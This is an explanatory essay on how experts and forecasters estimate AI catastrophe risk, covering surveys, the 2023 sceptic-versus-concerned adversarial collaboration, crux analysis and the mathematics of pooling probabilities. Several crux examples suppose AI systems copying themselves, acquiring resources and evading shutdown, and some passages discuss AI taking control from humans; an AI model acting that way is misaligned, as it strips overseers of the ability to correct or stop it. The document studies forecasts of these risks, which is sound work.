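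A median is a good summary when most answers lie near a single value, but it can mislead when they form two clusters. Suppose 51 forecasters say 0.1% and 50 say 20%. The median is 0.1%. If one person moves from the first cluster to the second, the median becomes 20%, and a policymaker who saw only the medians would think that opinion had shifted two-hundredfold. The quartiles would be 0.1% and 20% both before and after.

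Disagreement between forecasters is different from each forecaster's own uncertainty. A survey can record both when people forecast a quantity, because each person can give a range. In Wave 9, for example, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, and the experts saw a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. For a catastrophe, which either happens or doesn't, each person gives a single probability. A 10% based on years of careful modelling then looks the same in the survey as a 10% from someone who has no idea.

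### Who answers the surveys

The best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Roughly 40% of them gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, so the 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity reported in headlines in January 2024 was a poor guide to what many of them thought.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. This could happen if more worried researchers were more likely to reply. Only 17% of the researchers invited to the previous edition, in 2022, took part. Suppose 30% of all AI researchers would put the risk above 10%, and they are one and a half times as likely as the rest to answer a survey about the future of AI. With this fairly small difference in willingness to reply,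 they would make up 39% of respondents. Such a difference couldn't easily account for the whole minority, though, because if only 5% of researchers held that view, they would have to be about 13 times as likely as the rest to reply to make up four in ten respondents.

The share is higher in a more strongly self-selected group. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a survey in which three-quarters of respondents gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Half expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI characterised the respondents, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals of a kind fairly common in the AI safety community. An official who read only this survey would get a quite different impression of what people in AI believe from one who read only the 2023 survey.

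*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests that worry extends well beyond a small circle of campaigners, but it doesn't show how likely those researchers think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might favour a slowdown because so much is at stake, while someone who puts it at 20% might oppose one for fear that a less careful country would take the lead.

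### Much higher numbers from named researchers

In 2026, several people at leading AI companies gave estimates far above the panel's medians. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a chance of at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high", as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

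A note in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists even higher estimates: about 50% from Irving, with no time limit, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's figure assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so his overall estimate would be lower if he thinks either is likely.

These estimates cover periods from three years to no stated limit, and forecasters usually report panel results for 2100. One way to compare them is to ask what constant yearly risk would produce each one. If the risk is h every year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for n years is (1 − h)^n, so a total probability p corresponds to

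h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

| Who | Outcome | Stated probability | Equivalent constant risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% | 0.03% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% | 0.14% |
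| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% | Over 1% |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | 70% | 33% |

Hubinger's estimate and the panel's are both 10%, but Hubinger's yearly risk is more than seven times the panel's, and for a far worse outcome. The first and last rows differ by a factor of nearly 7,000.

This calculation distorts some views, because people who are very worried about AI seldom expect the risk to be constant. Hubinger's estimate, converted to a steady risk of about 1% a year, would imply a 54% chance of extinction by 2100, but his statement doesn't commit him to that. He may think that the danger will be greatest while AI is overtaking humans and much smaller afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models part of the danger in this way, with each increase in AI capability adding a certain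 amount of risk, however long the increase takes. It also cites a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that gives a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of AI during a full-speed takeoff, meaning a period of very rapid AI progress. That figure can't go in the table because it applies to a stage of development whose length in years is unknown.

Other public statements are vaguer. Axios reports estimates of 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. It also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, as seeing "meaningful risk"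 of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. He gave no number, so a reader might take "meaningful" to mean 2% or 40%.

A list of published estimates shows that some people in senior technical positions put the risk far above any of the medians in the 2022 tournament or Wave 9. It can't show what the typical researcher thinks, because newspapers don't choose whom to quote at random and someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to announce it.

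### Numbers that depend on the question

Question format had its most dramatic effect on the general public's estimates. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and were given examples of low probabilities. These estimates differ by a factor of 750,000, which is larger than the range of the middle 90% of estimates in the 2022 tournament.

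People who rarely think about tiny probabilities probably treat the scale, and any examples on it, as a guide to a reasonable answer. Psychologists call this anchoring. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% or 5% on a percentage scale because those seem like small numbers. The same person would have a different idea of small after seeing a list of one-in-a-million events, so neither median can safely be treated as the public's prior.

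Anchoring may also have affected the tournament's participants. Their background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts or survey results, four of which were exactly 5%. It also featured a prominent estimate of 10%, and one participant suspected that others had been reluctant to go higher because they saw that as the highest answer a sensible person could give. This might have pulled the experts' answers towards the single digits. But the superforecasters had the same material and still gave an extinction estimate eight times lower, so anchoring could explain the gap only if it affected the two groups differently.

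Estimates also depend on which outcome the question asks about. Suppose a researcher gives AI a 35% chance of taking control from humans and thinks a quarter of such takeovers would end in extinction. She would answer 35% in a survey about takeover and just under 9% in one about extinction. The summit survey combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, and one attendee put extinction alone below 10% but called disempowerment a significant possibility. Comparing the summit's 25% with the tournament's 3% therefore somewhat exaggerates the disagreement.

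A 2026 study of 272 experts produced much higher estimates than the panel's, but it used a much lower bar for catastrophe. It used the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The panel gave 1% by 2030, even with rapid progress. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, an announcement of the study, defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The panel's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people.

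The panel's smaller disaster is a fairer comparison because it used the same $100 billion figure. Experts gave that event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031, which implies roughly a 16% chance over the next five years. In the Delphi study, 18 risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent. They surely overlap, since a single cyberattack could count in several areas, so the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 10% upward. The published figures are therefore not enough to tell whether the two groups of experts disagree sharply or hardly at all.

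In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute misread a question from the panel's survey. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. Readers pointed out the difference, and the institute corrected both its report and its announcement.

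The distinction can change the result substantially. One expert might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panel member would choose "rapid", and expect nobody to choose it otherwise. Both would answer 23%, although the first expert gives rapid progress almost no chance. If both accepted the Wave 9 medians and treated anything short of rapid progress as slow, the first would put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2% and the second at nearly 4%.

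## Do forecasters disagree because of priors or because of evidence?

Lipman proved that a list of forecasts can't show whether people differ in their priors or in their information. To find out, someone has to watch them work from the same information. If they still disagree once they can state each other's case and have had time to think about it, different priors become a more plausible explanation.

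Conditional forecasts test this more directly. A forecaster gives her probability of catastrophe now and her probability if some event happened. The Bayes factor she assigns to the event is the new odds divided by the old odds. If two forecasters assign the event about the same Bayes factor and are still far apart afterwards, their disagreement does not come from how they interpret that event.

### Eight weeks of argument

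The 2023 adversarial collaboration between sceptics and people concerned about AI applied both tests. In such a project, opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and a version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The organisers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed. The eleven sceptics had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had explained their reasons well. The organisers expected the eleven concerned participants to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics began by reading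 essays on AI risk, and most later questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change their forecasts.

| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
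| Sceptics, at the start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% and 3% |
| Sceptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% and 2% |
| Concerned, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% and 65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% and 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. These three would probably have lowered their forecasts that spring even without the project.

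The two groups remained far apart when the organisers asked about a less extreme outcome. The original question counted a catastrophe short of extinction only if it kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years, so the disagreement could have been about whether a few people would survive. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%.

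At the end, the participants wrote down the best arguments on each side. The concerned participants correctly reported the sceptics' view that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly reported the concerned participants' view that nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue what its makers intend, and that competition tempts companies to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

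A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that survival requires many things to go right. This argument may be close to the centre of the dispute. Someone who thinks catastrophe requires ten separate steps, each with even odds, will put its probability at about 0.1%. Someone who thinks survival requires three separate safeguards to hold, each with a 93% chance, will put the probability of catastrophe at about 20%. Both have multiplied correctly, but they disagree about what happens by default, and people often mean something like this when they talk about a prior.

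### How much is a crux worth?

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was, nearly always by 2030, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers could then calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen, because the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each case is, must average to the participant's original probability of catastrophe.

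A crux is valuable to a forecaster if she expects the answer to move her a long way. Let p be her probability of catastrophe now and p′ her probability once she knows the answer. The size of the change is

p′ log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of this quantity over the possible answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

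In one example, Alice puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%; if not, it will fall to 15.7%. Using base-10 logarithms, the information values of these changes are 0.0080 and 0.0027, with an average of 0.0045 when weighted by her probabilities. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217, so this crux gives her about 2% of the information she could gain. That is comparable to the concerned group's better cruxes.

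The organisers also measured how much each crux would narrow the disagreement between two people. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The median result on this question came from a pair the report calls Blake and Yael, a sceptic and a concerned participant.

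| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The geometric mean of their odds implies a 22% chance of the finding. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point less than the current gap. On the organisers' logarithmic measure, learning the answer would remove 5.35% of the disagreement.

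Even this small convergence depends on who is right about how likely the finding is. A consistent forecaster can't expect her own probability to fall, and Yael's two conditional forecasts, weighted by her 31.5% probability of the finding, do average to her overall forecast of 22.9%. If her 31.5% is right, the expected gap in percentage points doesn't narrow. It narrows only to the extent that Blake is right to think the finding less likely, and then mainly because Yael becomes less worried.

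Measured in odds, the disagreement is larger and even more stable. Yael's odds of catastrophe are now about 150 times Blake's. They would be about 200 times his if evaluators found the abilities and about 120 times if they didn't. Blake gives the finding a Bayes factor of about 1.1 and Yael gives it about 1.5, so they disagree about what it would mean, but far less than they already disagree about the odds of catastrophe.

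The 5% figure doesn't show that evidence hardly matters to these people. Someone whose probability is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. So a sceptic's expected change has to be small, however open-minded she is. The median sceptic would have moved from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators had found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. The organisers also didn't ask how people would react to several surprises at once.

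### What the two groups agreed about

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic put the chance at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%. Their forecasts were also fairly close on whether AI would eventually do great harm, a broad category that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10.

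| At least one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(These are medians of separate answers, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

The sceptics expected trouble from AI to take longer, but they were evidently not confident that AI would turn out well. The median sceptic put the date when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future at 2450, while the median concerned participant put it at 2045. Some sceptics argued that even very capable AI would leave many important tasks to people, that machines would be slow to acquire physical skills, or that society might choose not to deploy them widely. These views fit the sceptics' starting assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

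The agreement over a thousand years is weaker than it appears, though, because two people can both say 35% while one imagines unhappiness and the other mass death. The median probabilities that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 were 0.02% and 12%.

The concerned group started from the record of more capable species displacing others, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One crux shows how much this matters. It asked whether by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to aligning AI with human intentions that convinced most people who had thought carefully about it. Both groups gave this a median probability of 5%. If it happened, the median concerned participant would have lowered their forecast from 25% to 2%, a Bayes factor of about 1/16, while the median sceptic would have stayed at 0.1%. Part of the difference may be because experts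 chosen by the concerned side would judge whether the solution worked.

It is unclear whether the concerned group trusts long arguments in general or only about AI. One reader of the summary objected that trusting them only about AI could be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, which takes several steps. The Forecasting Research Institute would like to find out whether the same people differ in this way in other debates.

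### Other explanations for the stalemate

The organisers recruited people from opposite ends of the debate, so the size of the gap between the two groups doesn't show how much forecasters in general disagree. Recruitment probably also made the participants harder to persuade. The sceptics had already spent months in the 2022 tournament, and anyone persuaded by the arguments there would have been too worried to qualify. People chosen for extreme answers also tend to give slightly less extreme ones when asked again, whatever they hear in between, which might explain some of the fall in the concerned group's estimates.

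Researchers who work with their opponents also often end in stalemate. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and about 41% said it was complicated. The AI forecasters don't look unusually stubborn by comparison.

A more serious rival explanation is that participants had evidence they couldn't share. A researcher who has spent years training AI systems may have a sense of what they will soon be able to do, and a superforecaster may have watched hundreds of dramatic predictions fail. It is hard to convey that kind of experience in a video call. Sometimes a participant held information back. One concerned participant thought that existing methods, cleverly combined and given more computing power, would be enough for superintelligence, but didn't want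 to go into detail in a fairly public setting. The others then had to decide how much weight to give an unexplained opinion. Most of the assigned reading also went to the sceptics, so the project was a more thorough test of whether they could be persuaded than of whether the concerned participants could. Even eighty hours spent on one question can't rule this explanation out.

Either side can easily be accused of motivated reasoning, but the accusation is hard to test. One reader of the summary argued that the concerned participants had more at stake, because if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. But a forecaster known for resisting exciting stories might also find it embarrassing to accept one. A refusal to change one's mind isn't enough to reveal a motive. *Dialogues with large language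 models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which conversations with an AI system, using evidence tailored to each person, durably weakened conspiracy beliefs that many had attributed to motivated reasoning. However, people can check many of the facts behind a conspiracy theory, and the participants in 2023 had no comparable facts to check about 2100.

The clearest sign of group loyalty is that, among the crux questions due to resolve by 2030, each group's most informative one was about whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would say that they had halved their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's forecast would have fallen to 6%, and if not, it would have risen to about 32%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said that the result would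 not change their forecasts. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would reach 5%.

Rosenberg and colleagues think people would more likely be responding to information than to social pressure. If someone whose judgment you trust changes her mind, she has probably learned something. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't explain why each group trusts the people it does. A belief about whose reasoning is reliable can be part of a prior, and from the outside it looks much like loyalty. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by showing participants the same argument attributed to different people.

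The two groups also sometimes read the same evidence differently, as with the alignment solution, but disagreements of this kind didn't always follow group lines. The organisers asked how the risk of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten participants said the risk would rise, eight said it would fall and four said it would stay the same. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of more dangerous AI to come. The concerned group split six to five on the direction, so this disagreement can't explain much of the gap between the groups.

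Two forecasters who start from the same probability but give the same event different Bayes factors may still have different priors in a wider sense, because an ur-prior includes a person's whole way of learning from evidence.

### Assuming that AI speeds up

In a 2025 pilot study, METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its effects. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When told to assume that AI systems were already outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts said 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%, so that one piece of evidence would have nearly settled their disagreement.

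The pattern was different for forecasts about society, where METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5% and the experts' were all above 18%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when they assumed that AI progress became three or even ten times as fast, so the gap remained. Doubling both, for example, would turn 0.5% into 1% and 18% into 36%. We would expect this under Bayes' rule from people who roughly agree on the strength of the evidence but have very different priors.

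The study had only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so METR treats the results as suggestive. The experts generally took the faster progress to mean that human-level AI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this, so some of the remaining gap between the two groups may still have been about AI.

### Where economists disagree

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar design to economic forecasts and measured how much of the disagreement came from each source. This larger study, by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed 69 economists, along with AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast the economy both overall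 and under each scenario.

The researchers wanted to separate disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is from disagreement about its effects. For example, two economists both expect 2% growth unless AI progress is rapid. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects it to bring 3% growth, so her overall forecast is 2.1%. The other gives it a 20% chance and expects 6% growth, so his is 2.8%. Adopting only his probability would raise her forecast to 2.2%, while adopting only his view of the effects would raise it to 2.4%. Their disagreement about effects therefore accounts for more of the gap between their forecasts.

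To do this for the whole group, Karger and colleagues asked for a low, a middle and a high figure for several outcomes, fitted a curve to each economist's answers, and combined the curves. They then used a standard identity:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

They then split each part into the uncertainty individual economists expressed and the differences between economists. Disagreement about AI's effects appears as differences between economists within the same scenario, and disagreement about AI progress appears as differences between them in the part that comes from the scenarios themselves.

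| Share of the variance in economists' forecasts | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about AI progress | Individual uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 2030 | 16.1% | 0.3% | 83.6% |
| Economic growth, 2050 | 19.4% | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 39.7% | 0.2% | 60.2% |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth, 2050 | 19.0% | 0.1% | 80.8% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. Nearly all of the variance that comes from disagreement concerns what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against Cunningham's earlier argument (2025) that people disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". The economists relied on historical growth rates, the slow adoption of earlier technologies, and demography in their written reasons. Karger and colleagues describe these as priors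 about economics and institutions that changed little with the assumed level of AI.

The scenarios may exaggerate the result. Each one combined progress in thinking tasks with progress in robotics, so two economists could both accept "rapid progress" but imagine different machines. The calculation would then count a disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues thought this effect was small because, in their written reasons, most people expected faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics than the scenarios described. The calculation also combined slow and moderate progress, although economists disagreed widely about which was more likely. For growth in 2030, a rough estimate from the published medians and quartiles suggests that separating them would add less than 2% of the total variance.

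A more important reason for the tiny share in the middle column is that these economists didn't expect rapid AI to change growth much, so their views on how soon capable AI would arrive had little effect on their growth forecasts. Their median forecast for 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% with rapid progress. If those two figures are the only possible growth rates, the forecasts of an economist who gives rapid progress a 7% chance and one who gives it 20% will differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. If rapid AI brought 30% growth instead, as some writers have suggested it could, the same two forecasts would differ by 3.6 points.

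Disagreement about the pace of AI probably accounts for more of the dispute over catastrophe than of the dispute over growth. The expert panel's median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. The sceptics and concerned participants of 2023 both expected powerful AI this century, but they disagreed by four centuries about when AI would displace humans as the main force in the world.

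## What do the pooling rules do, and which axioms can they satisfy?

At the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Most of the theory of opinion pools concerns two ways of combining such figures, the linear pool and the geometric pool. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 10.1% and the geometric pool gives 1.7%.

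### Two kinds of average

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average. If P₁, …, Pₙ are the probabilities of n people, and w₁, …, wₙ are weights that add up to one, the pooled probability of any event A is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

For the two medians, this is half of 0.12% plus half of 20%.

The geometric pool, also called the logarithmic pool, multiplies where the linear pool adds. It works on states, the mutually exclusive ways things could turn out. For each state s,

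P(s) = c × P₁(s)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ

where c is the number that makes the results add up to one. With only two states, catastrophe and no catastrophe, dividing one result by the other cancels c, and the pooled odds are the weighted geometric mean of everyone's odds. The sceptic's odds are 1 to 832 and the concerned forecaster's are 1 to 4. The square root of 832 × 4 is about 58, so the pooled odds are 1 to 58, or 1.7%.

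The next table keeps the concerned forecaster at 20% and varies the sceptic's estimate.

| Sceptic's estimate | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.0001% | 10.0% | 0.05% |
| 0 | 10% | 0 |

The sceptic's estimate adds almost nothing to the linear pool, which can't fall below half of 20%, so it hardly matters whether the sceptic puts catastrophe at one in a thousand or one in a million. The geometric pool has no such floor. Each hundredfold cut in the sceptic's odds cuts the pooled odds tenfold, and an estimate of exactly zero makes the pool zero, however many other people disagree. In the 2022 tournament, seven people gave extinction from AI no chance, and any one of them would have brought a geometric pool of the whole tournament to zero. Likewise, a single estimate of 100% makes the pool 100%. If one person says 0 and another says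 100%, every state gets zero and the pool is undefined, which is why Dietrich and List define the rule only for people who rule nothing out.

The linear pool favours the less extreme opinion, which for rare events is the higher one. When no opinion is near 0 or 100%, the linear and logarithmic pools give nearly the same result. For example, 30% and 60% pool to 45% under the linear rule and 44.5% under the logarithmic rule.

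### Who else is on the list?

Instead of arguing about the rules directly, theorists usually write down requirements, or axioms, that a good rule should meet and then work out which rules meet them. The least controversial is unanimity preservation. If everyone has the same probabilities, the pool should have them too:

if P₁ = … = Pₙ = Q, then P = Q

Both pools preserve unanimity, but doing so isn't always right. Dietrich and List imagine climate experts who all start from a much lower prior and reach 90%, each from private evidence. Their combined evidence supports a probability above 90%. Preserving unanimity is compelling when people have the same information, as the 2023 participants roughly did by the end.

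Eventwise independence requires that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the probabilities people give to that event. For each event A there must be some function D with

P(A) = D(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A))

A committee can then take its questions one at a time, and nobody can change its answer about snow by adding a question about hail. But the axiom also covers artificial compounds such as "snow or wind", where it seems more sensible to consider what people think about snow and about wind separately. The axiom also makes it hard to use people's expertise in particular subjects. Suppose an engineer gives powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving and an AI catastrophe 5%, while a historian says 60% and 30%. A committee that trusts the engineer about arrival and the historian about catastrophe gets a 10% chance that powerful AI arrives and a 30% chance that it arrives and causes a catastrophe,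 which is impossible. In a linear pool, each person's weight must be the same on every question.

Marginalisation is the requirement that merging outcomes before pooling give the same result as merging them afterwards. Write F for the pooling rule and an asterisk for the merging of some outcomes, such as different kinds of disaster, into one:

F(P₁*, …, Pₙ*) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)*

McConway proved in 1981 that this is equivalent to eventwise independence. The linear pool satisfies it and the geometric pool doesn't. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post arguing for the linear pool, gives an example with three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen.

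| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Geometric pool, one yes-or-no question at a time | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Geometric pool, all three outcomes together | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Linear pool, either way | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Pooling each outcome separately with the geometric rule gives probabilities that add up to only 97.4%. A reader of the post replied that one can simply rescale them. The response was that the probability of A would then depend on whether anyone also asked about B and C, and that asking would always move it in the same direction.

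That can matter for AI. Suppose a sceptic gives catastrophe 0.12% mainly because she doubts that powerful AI will arrive: she puts 90% on no powerful AI and 9.88% on powerful AI without a catastrophe. A concerned forecaster puts 12%, 68% and 20% on the same three outcomes. Pooled over all three, the geometric chance of catastrophe is 2.6%, not 1.7%. Geometric averages shrink wherever people disagree, so dividing "no catastrophe" more finely can only raise the pooled chance of catastrophe, and dividing "catastrophe" more finely can only lower it. Whoever draws up the list of outcomes therefore has some control over the answer. (The median sceptic of 2023 did expect powerful AI, and with figures like hers the difference almost vanishes.)

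Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, question whether marginalisation is a virtue. They imagine someone who wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California and asks two professors he has never met. To test them, he also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The professors give New Jersey probabilities of 85% and 90%, but the second is certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Someone who saw only the answers about New Jersey would weight the professors equally, but would ignore the second after seeing the other answers too. A rule with fixed weights that satisfies marginalisation wastes that information. The example counts against choosing the weights before seeing the answers more than against the linear formula, since a pooler can read all the answers first and then set the weights. Kyburg and Pittarelli also concede that people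 who believe in extraterrestrials may be well informed about where the suspected ones live.

### Pooling in steps

Estimates of AI risk often multiply the chance that powerful AI arrives by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Pooling each step separately can give a different result from pooling the totals. Suppose one forecaster says 90% and 1%, for a total of 0.9%, and another says 40% and 50%, for a total of 20%. The linear pool of the totals is 10.5%. Averaging each step gives 65% and 25.5%, which multiply to 16.6%. The second method combines one forecaster's confidence that AI is coming with the other's pessimism about it, although neither forecaster holds both views.

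Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, show that the order in which probabilities are pooled can also change the result. In their example, two people give probabilities for two connected events. Averaging their probabilities for one event, averaging their probabilities for the other given the first, and multiplying the two averages gives a 30% probability of both. Starting with the other event gives 33.3%, and directly averaging the two people's probabilities of both events gives 36%. They prove that only a rule that always copies one person can pool every conditional probability separately, respect unanimity and give the same result in any order.

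A group can still decide that some questions are basic and others derivative, pool its opinions on the basic ones, and let those answers constrain the rest. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalised. Part two*, develop this "premise-based" approach as an alternative to eventwise independence. It suits a panel whose members agree on which questions depend on which others. For AI, though, people could reasonably disagree about which questions are basic, and different choices would produce different risk estimates from the same opinions.

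### Does it matter when the news arrives?

External Bayesianity requires that pooling and then updating on shared evidence give the same result as updating and then pooling. Write L for evidence that everyone interprets in the same way, and Pᴸ for a probability function P after an update on it. Then

F(P₁ᴸ, …, Pₙᴸ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ

Suppose a laboratory publishes a finding with a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of catastrophe. If the policymaker has already pooled the sceptic's 0.12% and the concerned forecaster's 20%, she multiplies the pooled odds by 10. If she has not, the two forecasters first update to 1.2% and 71.4%, and she pools those.

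| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 52.8% | 36.3% |
| Geometric pool | 14.8% | 14.8% |

The geometric pool passes because a finding that multiplies everybody's odds by 10 multiplies their weighted geometric mean by 10^(w₁ + … + wₙ), which is 10 because the weights add up to one. If they added up to 1.5, as they might in a rule that extremizes, the same finding would multiply the pooled odds by about 32.

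Dietrich and List's main argument for the axiom is that a rule without it invites manipulation. Under the linear pool, a company with an alarming finding would want to publish it before the panel reports, so that the official risk is 36.3%, while a campaigner would prefer to hold it back until afterwards. If a law required action above 50%, the publication date would determine whether action was required.

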